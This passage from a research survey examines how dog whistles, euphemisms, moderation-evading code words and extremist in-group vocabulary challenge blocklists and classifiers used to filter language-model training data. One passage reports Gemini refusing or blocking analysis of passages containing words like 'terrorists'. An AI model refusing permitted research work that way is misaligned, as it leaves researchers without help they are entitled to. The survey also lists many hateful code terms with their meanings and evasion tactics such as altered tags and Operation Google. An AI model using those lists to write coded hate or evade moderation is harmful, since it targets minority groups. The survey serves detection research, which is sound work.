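2. The listener already believes that most people in the inner city are poor African Americans.
3. The listener concludes that the programme will mainly benefit poor African Americans.

The speaker may have intended this or may have no idea that listeners hold the belief in step 2. The listener can then oppose the programme for racial reasons and still say, even privately, that the objection is about cities or taxes. Khoo uses this to explain an experiment by Ismail White, in which participants read a news story about a congressman defending food stamps as a help to "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Among white participants, racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition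 only in the "inner city" version. The version that named African Americans did not have this effect, presumably because it left participants without a non-racial reason to give for their opposition.

Khoo raises a difficulty for the theory. If the effect of "inner city" depends only on what people believe about the place, the phrase "densely populated, high crime, urban areas" should have the same effect, and it may not. Khoo answers that people can believe something about a place under one description and not under another, much as someone can think a street runs north when arriving by train and east when arriving on foot. A rival explanation is that "inner city" triggers an association with race without any reasoning. That theory predicts an effect even when the congressman mentions the term only to criticise it, or when the words flash on a screen too briefly to read. Khoo says the evidence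 is too thin to decide between the two, and holds the simple theory provisionally.

If Khoo is right, the word itself has no hidden meaning for a filter to find, and deleting it would leave other descriptions that might lead readers to the same conclusion. The theory also suggests a better target: texts that teach readers the belief in step 2, since those that state it openly are easier to recognise than texts that merely rely on it.

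The accounts are more compatible than they may appear. *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* describes Henderson and McCready's 2019 paper as adding social meaning to Khoo's account. The accounts also rely on different examples. Listeners can plausibly infer who a speaker is from an evangelical phrase, but people of every political persuasion use "inner city", so the speaker's persona seems less likely to explain that phrase's effects.

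### A glossary of 340 dog whistles

Most earlier research looked at a few dog whistles at a time, often just one. Mendelsohn and colleagues gathered 340 English expressions, mostly American, with over 1,000 variant forms, from academic work, journalism, blogs and wikis such as RationalWiki. Each entry has an explanation, a source and at least one real example. They labelled 193 entries as formal, meaning they began offline or could appear in a politician's speech, and 147 as informal, meaning they began on the internet.

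The classification extends Henderson and McCready's two types. The first row below lists expressions that only signal a persona, and the other rows list those that also convey a message.

| What the expression does | Entries | Subtypes, with their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Signals the speaker's persona | 87 | Symbols (35), names insiders use for themselves (32), shared culture (18), other in-group labels (2) |
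| Stands for a target group | 135 | Labels based on a stereotype, like "cosmopolitan" (64), looser descriptions, like "inner city" (34), arbitrary substitutes (23), a person or institution representing the group, like Willie Horton (10), sound-alikes (4) |
| Names a policy, value or other idea | 118 | Policies, like "law and order" (41), values, like "family values" (37), other concepts, like "New World Order" (29), in-group humour (11) |

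Seventy-six entries signal racist attitudes, 73 transphobic, 73 antisemitic and 48 white supremacist. A few of the other 70 signal that the speaker is religious or liberal.

The researchers admit that they are outsiders to nearly all these groups and opposed to many of them, and that insiders have little reason to help, so some classifications rely on what critics say. The glossary lists "sex-based rights" as transphobic, citing a blog post by an opponent of the people who use the phrase, many of whom would reject that reading. Other entries, such as "baby mama", originated in African American English before racists took them up. A blocklist made from the glossary would remove the original uses along with the racist ones.

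The researchers also searched a century of speeches in the US Congress for the racial entries. The share of speeches containing one began to rise after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954 and kept rising until the 1990s. The search did not separate coded from literal uses, so this is only a rough picture, but it agrees with historians' accounts. In 1988 the members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton were extremely conservative on average, but after the public criticism, the average speaker who used the name quickly became more liberal. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealised life cycle for such expressions, based on the benefit users expect and how easily they can deny the coded meaning. A filter that adds a term once it has become notorious may mostly catch people discussing the scandal.

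Mendelsohn and colleagues tested Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, on sentences built from 237 hateful templates in HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors. Each template has a gap for the name of a group, which they filled with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle aimed at Black, Jewish or transgender people. This gave them 7,665 sentences.

For all three groups, sentences with dog whistles received lower average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity than the same sentences with group names. Slurs, especially antisemitic ones, also scored lower on average than ordinary group names, although the service nearly always rated the best-known slur for Black people as more toxic than "Black". The researchers suspect that the service did not recognise some of the slurs as names for people.

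The result is a little less damning than it sounds, because Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, and many readers would be less offended by a sentence about "cosmopolitans" than by one about Jews. A low score can accurately predict that reaction and still be useless to a developer who wants to remove antisemitism. But the test was easier for the classifier than real dog whistles would be. The templates are hateful even without the group name, whereas people who use dog whistles in earnest tend to avoid open hatred in the rest of the sentence.

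The paper also includes an early test of GPT-3, now of historical interest. The researchers asked the model for examples of dog whistles in many different ways, and its combined answers included 153 of the 340, or 45%. It produced 69% of the formal entries but only 13% of the informal ones. When asked what a given expression meant, it gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers. That rose to 54% when the prompt defined a dog whistle and asked what the expression "secretly" meant. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-3 had learned these meanings from extremists' own writing or from articles exposing them.

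### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tried to separate coded uses of the glossary's expressions from literal ones. They collected comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums and speeches given in the US Congress since 1900, and kept about 7.1 million passages containing one of the expressions. Many of these passages used the expression in its ordinary sense. "Soy", for instance, usually refers to a bean, but some people online use it to mock liberal men as effeminate.

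The researchers first gave four language models 100 passages, half of which contained a dog whistle, and asked whether one was present and what it meant. Without worked examples, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present in 85% of cases, compared with 67% for 62 crowd workers and 50% for random guessing. Explaining the dog whistle was harder. The best model, Google's Gemini with a few worked examples, scored 73.5%, and the crowd workers 47%. The models often detected something wrong with a passage but attributed it to a provocative phrase that was not coded.

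The team then made the task easier by telling the model which expression to look at and what its coded meaning was, and asking which of about ten passages used it in that sense. They put the same question to the model several times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. On 124 hand-labelled passages covering 13 expressions, 96% of the passages that GPT-4 marked as coded were correct. Gemini and Mixtral did worse, partly because they sometimes refused to answer. Gemini's interface blocked answers about passages with words such as "terrorists", which makes it less useful for finding hate speech.

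The team ran this method on 100,000 of the 7.1 million passages, using three rounds of GPT-4, and it marked 16,550 as coded. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85.3% were correct. In some of the others, the writer was using the expression as a dog whistle, but not with the meaning in the glossary. For example, "terrorists" meant liberals instead of Muslims. Counting these as correct raises the figure to 89.4%.

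Most of the remaining errors were passages in which the speaker referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it. For example, in 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney told Congress that Muslims abroad feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam. The passage refers to the association between terrorism and Muslims to object to it, so it fails the second condition for worldview-level toxicity, and a filter should keep it. Kruk and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring consistent answers made the method miss more coded passages. That matters little to someone collecting examples for research, but a developer using the method as a filter would leave the missed passages in the training data.

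### An illustrative calculation

GPT-4 classified about a sixth of the passages as coded, even though the team had looked for them in controversial forums and a legislature. The share must usually be lower on the open web. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most glossary terms may have more innocent uses than coded ones, and give "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as examples.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 1,000,000 documents and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, use it as a dog whistle. Blocklisting the phrase removes those 5,000 documents and 995,000 ordinary ones.

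Suppose the developer has a detector that catches 80% of the coded uses and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 4,000 coded documents and 49,750 ordinary ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. The detector is far better than the list because it leaves more than 945,000 ordinary documents unflagged, but it misses 1,000 coded ones.

The same detector looks much better where coded uses are common:

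| Share of documents that are coded | Coded documents flagged | Ordinary documents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 47,500 | 46% |
| 50% | 400,000 | 25,000 | 94% |

Researchers often build test sets in which about half the examples are coded, as in the bottom row. A developer who reads "94% precision" in a paper and applies the detector to the web may get the precision in the top row instead, unless they first narrow the search using other information, such as the site a document comes from.

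The 5% rate of wrong flags is invented, but the Silent Signals figures allow a rough comparison. If 14.7% of the 16,550 passages were wrong, GPT-4 mislabelled about 2,400 ordinary passages. At most 86,000 of the 100,000 were ordinary, so it wrongly flagged at least 2.8% of them. At that rate, and still catching 80% of dog whistles, about one flag in eight would be right in the 0.5% case. A newer judge could do much better, because current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 of that study and ordinary web pages may be easier to recognise than Reddit arguments. But for half its flags to be right in that case, it could wrongly flag no more than 0.4% of ordinary documents.

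### Finding new dog whistles

The glossary and Silent Signals cover only expressions that someone has already noticed. In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested whether software can find unlisted ones. They gave each program a collection of posts and a fifth of the glossary expressions known to occur in those posts, then checked how many of the rest the program could find.

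The researchers used three collections. The first was the Reddit part of Silent Signals, in which GPT-4 had labeled every post as coded. The second was about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right. The third and most realistic was 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained a glossary expression, though not necessarily in its coded sense.

Older methods look for words that appear in the same contexts as known dog whistles. Sasse and colleagues scored these methods from 0 to 100 on a combination of precision and recall that gives more weight to precision. The best score was 5.9 on Reddit and no more than 2.5 on the other two collections.

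Their own system, EarShot, turns posts into strings of numbers, as the Apertus filter does with documents, and finds the nearest neighbour of every post that contains a known dog whistle. In one version, a language model lists any dog whistles in these neighbours. In a more cautious version, a hate speech classifier or a language model first discards posts that seem harmless, and a separate program picks out the key words from the rest.

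| Collection | Version of EarShot | Suggestions that were in the glossary | Remaining expressions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Model lists dog whistles | 20% | 56% |
| Gab | Cautious | 15% | 2% |
| Twitter | Cautious | 10% | 1.5% |
| Twitter | Model lists dog whistles | 0.9% | 60% |

On Twitter, the cautious version found only about two of roughly 140 expressions. The other version found most of them, but it also made more than a hundred wrong suggestions for each correct one. Some suggestions counted as wrong may be real dog whistles that the glossary lacks, so the precision figures are probably too low. The recall figures may be too high, because the glossary could have been in the language models' training data.

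EarShot missed emojis, expressions that depend heavily on context, such as "Federal Reserve", and recent coinages, such as "jogger", which racists adopted in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man. On Gab, the cautious version mostly returned open slurs. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to the classifier in the first step, which kept the most openly abusive posts and discarded the subtle ones. A developer who used a toxicity classifier to collect candidates for a new blocklist would have the same problem.

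The language models in EarShot were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and newer ones would presumably do better. *IYKYK* (2025) studies more fully how well language models identify and decode the private vocabulary of extremist groups. Earlier work had tested this in context on only a handful of examples. In 2026 other researchers published DogBench, a benchmark about dog whistles.

Low precision matters less at this stage than in a filter, because the reviewers check expressions instead of documents. The version of EarShot that found 60% of the Twitter expressions would have produced roughly 9,000 suggestions, which a few people could read in several days. But most people who write "jogger" mean someone out running, so reviewers who confirmed that it was a dog whistle could not simply put it on a blocklist. They would still need a way to tell the coded uses from the rest.

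## The euphemism treadmill and the replacement of words under moderation

Anyone who maintains a list of hateful terms has to update it as the language changes. "Moron" was once a medical diagnosis, and it became an insult over decades as people's associations with it changed. "Jogger" acquired its coded meaning quickly because racists wanted a new word. A blocklist goes out of date in both cases, but much faster in the second.

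The slow process is the *euphemism treadmill*, in which a mild word for something unpleasant or embarrassing takes on the bad associations of the thing it names, until people find it offensive and choose a new word, which then goes the same way. The name comes from the psychologist Pinker (1994), in *The Euphemism Treadmill*, an article that the *New York Times* first printed as "The Game of the Name". Pinker was responding to *Los Angeles Times* guidelines that banned or restricted some 150 words and phrases. One of the article's examples is the series "slum", "ghetto", "inner city" and then, according to those guidelines, "slum" again. Although "inner city" was a polite term in this series, Hurwitz and Peffley found that adding it to a survey question was enough to make racial attitudes affect the answers.

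Pinker's explanation is that people memorise which word goes with which thing and soon forget how the word was made. Few people, for example, think of "breakfast" as breaking a fast. So even a name coined to be kind soon takes on whatever people feel about the thing it names. Pinker writes that "concepts, not words, are in charge". On this view, names for minorities will stop changing when people regard the minorities as equals.

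Linguists had described the process long before. Burridge, in *Euphemism and Language Change*, quotes Otto Jespersen, who in 1905 called it "the usual destiny of euphemisms", and Wiktionary's *euphemism treadmill* credits Sharon Henderson Taylor with the term "euphemism cycle" in 1974. Pinker returned to the subject in his 2002 book *The Blank Slate*, which Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for How Our Language Evolves* gives as the origin of the name "euphemism treadmill". Burridge and Keith Allan state as a law that bad connotations drive out good ones. In support, Burridge cites a 1957 study in which Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words on scales between opposites such as good and bad. Unfavourable associations tended to dominate how people interpreted the surrounding expression.

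### Terms for intellectual disability

Doctors once used "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" as grades in a classification of intelligence. According to Cambridge Blog's *Ableist language and the euphemism treadmill* (2020), "idiot" dates from the fourteenth century and "imbecile" from the sixteenth, while "moron" is a much later replacement for "simpleton" and "feebleminded". An American professional association founded in 1876 had "idiotic" and "feebleminded" in its name, and according to Pacific Standard, people then considered these words compassionate. By 1933 the association had replaced both with "mental deficiency". It changed this to "mental retardation" in 1987 and to "intellectual and developmental disabilities" in 2007.

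A blocklist ignores when a text was written. "Moron" is a diagnosis in a school doctor's report from 1915 but an insult in a comment from 2015. A developer who deleted every page with the older terms would lose much of the written history of disability, including records of how institutions mistreated people. But a list of modern insults could easily miss a 1920s pamphlet that calls for sterilising "the feebleminded", because the pamphlet expresses a toxic worldview in what was then respectable language.

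### Euphemisms that stay polite

Some words hardly change in connotation. Burridge points out that "pass away" has meant dying since the fourteenth century and that "elderly", in use since the early 1600s, is still not disrespectful. "Geriatric", by contrast, began as a neutral medical word in the 1920s and had become contemptuous in everyday speech by the 1960s.

In 2006 McGlone, Beck and Pfiester argued that familiarity protects a euphemism. Listeners process a familiar phrase without much thought, whereas an unusual one makes them wonder why the speaker avoided the plain word. People in their survey rated "pass away" as more polite than "jump the last hurdle". Burridge replies that a phrase has to stay in use for some time before it becomes familiar, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Euphemisms that last also tend to be vague. For example, "elderly" suggests only that someone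 is somewhat old. Even so, Burridge regards euphemisms that last as an anomaly.

McGlone and colleagues also proposed that people adopt new words when the thing itself changes. On this account, "water closet" gave way to later terms because the fixture had changed. Burridge finds this unconvincing for technology, since people usually keep the old word. For example, a dashboard was originally a board that kept mud off a coach driver.

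Other euphemisms settle into neutral terms. *Searching for PETs* (Lee, Gavidia and colleagues, 2022) describes expressions that people use so often for a sensitive subject that they become the accepted name for it. Words can also take on more positive meanings, which linguists call "amelioration" (Grammarphobia, *On the euphemism treadmill*, 2026). Burridge's examples include "queer", which many people now prefer because it covers more groups than "gay" and "lesbian". An old blocklist would treat such a word as a slur long after the people it names had adopted it.

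Large collections of dated text could show how common each outcome is, but researchers have mostly used them for other questions. Kapron-King and Xu (2021), in *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism*, paired 106 euphemisms with the blunter words they replace. They counted both in Reddit posts, the *New York Times* and the debates of the Canadian and US legislatures, covering various periods between 1951 and 2020. For each pair they calculated:

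*euphemism share = uses of the euphemism / (uses of the euphemism + uses of the blunter word)*

Some pairs come from successive stages of the treadmill. "Illegal immigrant" is the euphemism for "illegal alien" in one pair and the blunter term for "undocumented immigrant" in another. But the researchers were testing whether women use euphemisms more than men, and found that they don't. They measured word frequency, which doesn't show whether people have begun to find a word offensive. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022) covers 184 possible euphemisms that were common in January 2022, so it can't show change over time. Aaron's *An Awkward Companion* (2010) follows a change of meaning through twentieth-century texts, but only for the word "lame".

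Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024), in *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, come closer to testing Pinker's explanation. They estimated how negative the stereotypes of 58 stigmatised groups were from the words that appeared in similar contexts to the groups' names in millions of English-language books from 1900 to 2000. Average negativity showed no meaningful trend. That fits the idea that a new name doesn't improve a group's reputation, though the average can hide stereotypes that became less negative for some groups and more negative for others.

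The newest evidence comes from *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), which started with 21,263 entries from nine lists and dictionaries of abusive language and identified 19 words that turned hateful while keeping their harmless sense, among them "snowflake", "curry" and "retarded". All 19 moved from harmless to hateful, which the researchers attribute to their sources, because old newspapers seldom printed abuse and most of the modern text came from extremist forums. Since they selected words that had shifted, their list also can't show how often words shift.

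A direct test of the treadmill would need a set of euphemisms in use at an early date, chosen without regard to what became of them later. Researchers could then track each one's connotations through dated text and count how many euphemisms became offensive, stabilized or disappeared.

### Altered tags on Instagram

People who replace a word to get past moderators want fellow members to understand it but moderators and their software to overlook it, whereas a polite speaker wants everyone to understand a euphemism without taking offence. *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (Lee, Feldman and Peng, 2022) excludes code words from its definition of euphemism, although some other researchers include them. People replace code words more because outsiders discover them than because the words become embarrassing. Burridge gives the example of street names for drugs, which users have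 to replace once outsiders learn them.

In 2012 Instagram began to block searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and to put warnings on others. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 for *#thyghgapp* (2016) and found that users had adopted increasingly complex misspellings of the restricted tags. Participation and support were 15 to 30% higher in the communities that used the altered tags. Content under these tags also discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the larger community did, according to the university's account of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016). The team suggested letting people search for the tags but showing them links to help organisations.

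The university's headline also claims that banning words "makes it worse", which is more than the study can show. There was no comparable Instagram without the ban, and the users who followed the altered tags may already have been the most committed. Altered spelling can also signal membership. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), which covers over two million posts, reports that altered spellings became more frequent over time and describes distinctive spelling as one way communities build solidarity, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth was a response to moderation. The restricted tags were also about eating disorders, so the case applies to hateful text only by analogy. An altered tag like the one in the study's title at least has no innocent meaning, so it is as easy to add to a blocklist as #WPWW.

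### Operation Google

4chan users began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies on 22 September 2016, when a thread on the site's politics board called for "Operation Google". Google had announced software to detect abusive comments, and the operation was meant to confuse such software. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, found that "google" appeared there at over five times its normal rate that day, and "Skype", which stood for Jews, at almost double. By 26 September the burst had died down, although both words stayed somewhat more common than before. Users did not noticeably reduce their use of the open slurs, presumably because they had little need to hide them on their own board.

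The campaign appeared to have very little effect on Twitter. The researchers searched a 1% sample of public tweets for five hashtags connected with it. On the busiest day, the most common hashtag appeared in only 5 of about 3 million tweets. They did not count tweets that used the code words without a hashtag, so the true figure must be higher, but they note that the campaign received more press coverage than its size would suggest.

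Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the code words and collected over a million tweets posted over about a month after the campaign began. They then labelled random tweets until they had 1,048 hateful and 951 harmless examples. A tweet counted as hateful only if its author used a code word to target a community. They labelled "I skype my mom everyday" as harmless, along with a tweet warning a racist user that everybody now understood the code.

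The researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in each tweet and tested it on tweets held back from training. It classified 79.4% correctly, missing 175 hateful tweets and wrongly flagging 236 harmless ones. All 1,999 tweets contained a code word, so a blocklist of the code words would have flagged all 951 harmless ones. The classifier did better by using the other words in each tweet, although none of them helped much on its own. The most informative, the hashtag #MAGA, had a correlation of only 0.15 with the hateful label.

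Magu and colleagues also looked for new code words among the accounts that had used the old ones most. They found none and concluded that people adopt such words slowly. A month is a short time, and the accounts may have had no reason to change if Twitter wasn't removing the tweets, but the result doesn't fit the idea that users replace code words as soon as researchers notice them.

### How fast a list ages

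Suppose a community always has 100 code words in use, and each month it drops 5% of them and invents as many new ones. A moderator who lists all 100 today and never updates the list will find that the share still in use after *t* months is:

*share still current = 0.95^t*

If 5% of the remaining terms fell out of use each month (an invented rate), 54% would be left after one year and 29% after two. Burridge cites a study of student slang at the University of North Carolina in which fewer than 10% of the expressions survived fifteen years. If they disappeared at a steady rate, at least 1.27% of the remaining expressions were lost each month.

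| Terms lost each month | Current after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (invented) | 54% | 29% | 5% |
| 1.27% (student slang) | 86% | 74% | 46% |

Both rows rest on the doubtful assumption that a term is equally likely to disappear at any age. Some words probably vanish within weeks while others stay for years. Suppose half of the terms disappear at 10% a month and the other half never do. The list still loses 5% of its terms in the first month, but 64% are current after a year and 54% after two. A researcher who extrapolated from the first month's loss would therefore badly overestimate how fast the list ages.

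Some evidence suggests that established in-group words are stable. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (2024) tracks vocabulary in the manosphere, a group of online men's communities hostile to feminism. Rare words generally changed more in use than common ones, but the in-group terms changed less than their frequency would predict. This result describes how members used the words and doesn't directly measure how many they abandoned.

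Updating a blocklist helps only after somebody notices the new terms. If that takes six months, the list always lacks the terms that are less than six months old. If 5% of the terms in use are replaced each month, the missing ones make up about 26% of the total (1 − 0.95^6).

### Training data as an archive

A moderator needs a blocklist that works on today's posts. If moderators start deleting a word, people who use it see their posts disappear and can switch to another. People wrote most pretraining data before the developer built the filter, so they could not have adapted to it. A code word that went out of use in 2017 is useless to a moderator now, but it still appears in posts from 2016.

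Suppose a developer compiles a list today to filter ten years of text, with equal amounts from every month, under the same model with 5% turnover and a six-month delay. The list already includes every code in text more than six months old, even those nobody uses any more, so only the last six months of text contain unlisted codes. Averaged over the ten years, about 0.8% of the codes in use are missing from the list, compared with 26% for the moderator. If the developer filters only the past year's text, 8% are missing.

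Old codes are also fairly easy to look up once someone has written about them. Magu and colleagues published six of the Operation Google words with their meanings within about half a year of the campaign. In the same year, *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (Taylor, 2017) described a program for learning such words from the posts of extremist communities. Dictionaries record many other codes.

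Ideally, word lists for an archive would record when each word was hateful, but that information is harder to find. Franzese and colleagues took their definitions from Wiktionary, whose example quotations often lacked dates. They also cite earlier research finding that language models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as though it always had been. To avoid this, they first showed a model only the definitions. Then they asked two of Google's Gemini 3 models to judge 522 candidates, once in the role of an early twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one. Repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words that had changed, so the researchers pooled ten runs of each. A developer who asks a single model once whether a word was an insult in 1910 should not put much trust in the answer.

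The archive does contain evasive language, such as altered tags and company names, because many of its writers were trying to get past moderators on Instagram or Twitter. A few people also respond to AI developers, for example by planting text to spoil training data. But most writers don't know which pages a developer discards and lose nothing when it happens, whereas they lose readers when moderators delete a post or ban an account.

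A developer with a carefully dated list still faces three gaps. The gap for recent text is the smallest in the example above, but it matters more to developers who keep adding new crawls. A model trained on those crawls may learn a new code before any glossary includes it.

The example also assumes that somebody exposes every code within six months. Small groups can keep a code private for years, and nobody can count those that stay secret. If a tenth of all codes never became public, the developer would miss at least that tenth no matter how old the text was.

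Ordinary words that also have a hateful sense are the hardest to deal with, and a historical archive contains even more of their harmless uses than modern text does. In American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, Franzese and colleagues found "swine" 37,265 times and "snowflake" 10,836 times, compared with 237 and 1,923 times in their modern collection. Fifteen of their 19 words appeared more often in the newspapers. These counts don't show that the words were relatively more common then, because the newspaper archive has about 1.08 billion sentences. But a developer who added "swine" to a blocklist would remove farming news along with the insults.

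## In-group code in closed communities

*In-group code*, which linguists also call a cryptolect, is vocabulary that a community develops and outsiders do not understand. Anyone can read Stormfront without an account, but a newcomer may not understand its posts. One post in *IYKYK* begins with "Kigy" ("Klansman I Greet You") and ends with "KLASP" ("Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle"). The study also covers a forum for incels, or "involuntary celibates", men who largely blame women for their lack of a partner. Incels write "roping" for suicide and "going ER" for a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger.

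Slang is informal vocabulary, and it often spreads to the general public, as "woke" did. Jargon is the technical vocabulary of a profession. Outsiders may not follow it, but doctors and lawyers use it mainly to be precise with colleagues. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, which people usually learn as children, so speakers of African American English are not speaking in code. Unlike "KLASP", a dog whistle has an ordinary meaning that outsiders accept.

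These categories overlap in practice. The *IYKYK* annotation instructions count dog whistles such as "cope" as in-group language, along with borrowed words such as "clavicles" (incels often discuss bone structure).

### Membership and secrecy

In 1980 Glendon Drake described two social functions of in-group code. It keeps outsiders, including moderators, from following a conversation, and it shows that the speaker knows and accepts the group's norms. De Kock (2024), in *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities*, cites evidence that people in extremist forums who used more of the group's jargon also posted more and had more contacts there, and that early adopters of the jargon later showed more signs of radicalisation.

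Members can signal that they belong while talking about anything. An incel forum user writes, "You should gymcel to looksmaxx and healthmaxx primarily", meaning that people should exercise mainly for their looks and health. The advice is harmless, but hardly anyone outside the community would word it that way.

In *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) labelled thousands of Stormfront sentences by hand and found that 86% were not hateful. The sections on homeschooling, gatherings and youth issues had the most non-hateful sentences. Even "white power" and "pro white" were more typical of non-hateful sentences. But the researchers counted a sentence as hateful only if it deliberately attacked a group, so the 86% includes some praise for the movement that would still count as worldview-level toxicity.

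Secrecy also made hateful sentences harder to label. The annotators had to read earlier posts before they could label 23% of the hateful sentences, compared with 8% of the others. They usually needed this context because they didn't know the slang or couldn't tell whom the writer was insulting.

### Polari and Aesopian language

Sex between men was a crime in Britain until Parliament partly legalised it in 1967, so gay men had good reason to hide what they were saying. Many used a vocabulary called Polari, mostly between the 1930s and the 1970s. Lancaster University's *Polari*, a page by the linguist Paul Baker, describes a collection of almost 500 terms from sources such as Italian, rhyming slang, words spelt backwards and the cant of criminals and travelling players. Nearly every speaker knew about 20 of them, including "bona" (good), "vada" (look) and "omi" (man), but most knew only a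 few of the rest.

In the 1950s police raided private drinking clubs and made mass arrests. *Fabulosa!* (Baker, 2019) describes how Polari let gay people talk on buses and Underground trains without giving themselves away. They also used it to find one another. A man could mention "camping about" to a stranger and, if the stranger looked puzzled, treat the remark as a misunderstanding. Mostly, though, speakers used Polari to gossip, and some used it to insult people. The drag queen Bette Bourne recalled slipping into it "without even thinking really".

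Polari declined because a 1960s BBC radio comedy made some of its words familiar, the change in the law reduced the need for secrecy, and gay liberationists came to dislike its camp style. Unlike the drug dealers who replace a street name once outsiders learn it, Polari speakers mostly stopped needing a code.

Writers under censorship have used a different technique, because a page of unknown words would alert the censor. They tell an apparently innocent story that informed readers recognise as criticism of the state. The Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin, who used the technique under the tsars, called it *Aesopian language*, after Aesop's animal fables. Other writers continued to use it under Soviet rule. It resembles a dog whistle more than Polari, because the censor believes he has understood the text.

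A filter that removed text for being secretive would remove both Polari and Aesopian fables. Software that flagged rare words shared by a small circle would catch Polari, and a language-model judge told to flag hidden meanings would catch an Aesopian fable if it was capable enough to detect the hidden meaning. Yet most gossip in Polari contains no claims about the worth of any group.

### Finding code words from who uses them

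Glossaries of in-group code depend on experts noticing a word. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* describes a method called LISTN-C, which ranks a community's words by who uses them and when, so that experts only need to check the top of the list. The method requires posts with user names and dates, and works as follows:

1. The program divides the posts into periods, such as months. For each period it builds a table with a row for every user and a column for every word. Each cell records how much more often the user writes the word than people on Reddit in general: *score = log(P(word | user) / P(word))*. Negative scores become zero.
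2. It gives every user and every word a list of 100 numbers. It adjusts these until multiplying a user's list by a word's list, number by number, and adding up the results comes close to the score in the table. Users who favour the same unusual words end up with similar lists.
3. It fits all the periods together, with a penalty for large changes from one to the next, so a word's numbers shift only if people's use of the word does.
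4. It sorts users with similar lists into five clusters and averages the lists in each cluster.
5. It multiplies each cluster's average by each word's list, which gives the word's relevance to that cluster in that period. The word's final score is the highest of these.

For example, if "cope" makes up one in 250 of a user's words but one in 10,000 on Reddit generally, the ratio is 40 and the score is about 3.7. The word "the" is about equally common in both and scores close to zero. A word's final score is its highest across clusters and periods, so it can rank near the top even if only one faction used it for a few months.

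De Kock trained the program on more than four million posts from 2018, mostly from manosphere forums on Reddit. The test used 1,803 words, about half of them real in-group terms, and measured average precision, which is high when the real terms rank near the top. LISTN-C scored 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the best older method and 0.52 for a random order. Replacing the five clusters with one average for the whole community lowered the score to 0.63. Adding data on which users posted in the same threads made no significant difference, so knowing who shared a vocabulary was apparently enough.

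The test words came from existing lexicons and from the words that LISTN-C and an older method ranked highest, so the result doesn't show how many terms all of these sources missed.

LISTN-C has other limits for developers filtering training data. It gives each word a single score, so it can't distinguish an incel's use of "cope" from a nurse's, and it ignores words that 20 or fewer people use. It also needs the community's own posts, but de Kock notes that some extremists gather on Telegram and Discord, which outsiders can't easily read. Web corpora seldom record who wrote each forum post, so developers would have to collect forum archives separately. Still, the method could shorten the delay before a new code word reaches a list, because nobody has to expose the word first.

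### How well language models read the code

For *IYKYK*, de Kock and colleagues collected every public post on Stormfront and the incel forum up to November 2024, 19.4 million in total and about half from each. They ran LISTN-C on each forum and kept the 3,050 highest-ranked words, this time including ordinary words that might be dog whistles. For each forum, a doctoral researcher who specialised in the group then judged each word. The main criterion was whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make that person seem more likely to belong to the group. Listeners make the same inference about the speaker of a dog whistle. The experts accepted 1,401 incel words and 399 Stormfront words.

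The team tested seven language models from 2024 on two recognition tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a given word was in-group language. In the other, it had to list all the in-group words in a post, and the researchers checked whether it had handled one particular word correctly. Llama 3.3, which had done best at judging single words, was the only model given a third task, defining words that the experts had accepted. Experts graded its 2,400 definitions.

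The team scored recognition with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

F1 also depends on how common the real terms are. A program that marked every word as a real term would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of words on the list that are real terms. The third row of the table gives that program's F1, calculated from the team's counts.

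| | Incel forum | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Real terms among the 3,050 words | 1,401 | 399 |
| Best F1 for judging single words | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| F1 from always answering "yes" | 63% | 23% |
| Correct definitions, given ten example posts | 90.3% | 73.5% |

The model scored higher on incel vocabulary, but it beat blind guessing by 17 points on that test and by 41 points on Stormfront. The higher incel score is therefore due in large part to the makeup of the test. Full instructions, which named the forum and gave examples, raised the best scores by about ten points over a bare definition of in-group language. Adding sample posts increased the share of "yes" answers, which raised recall and lowered precision. Scores for finding terms within posts were similar.

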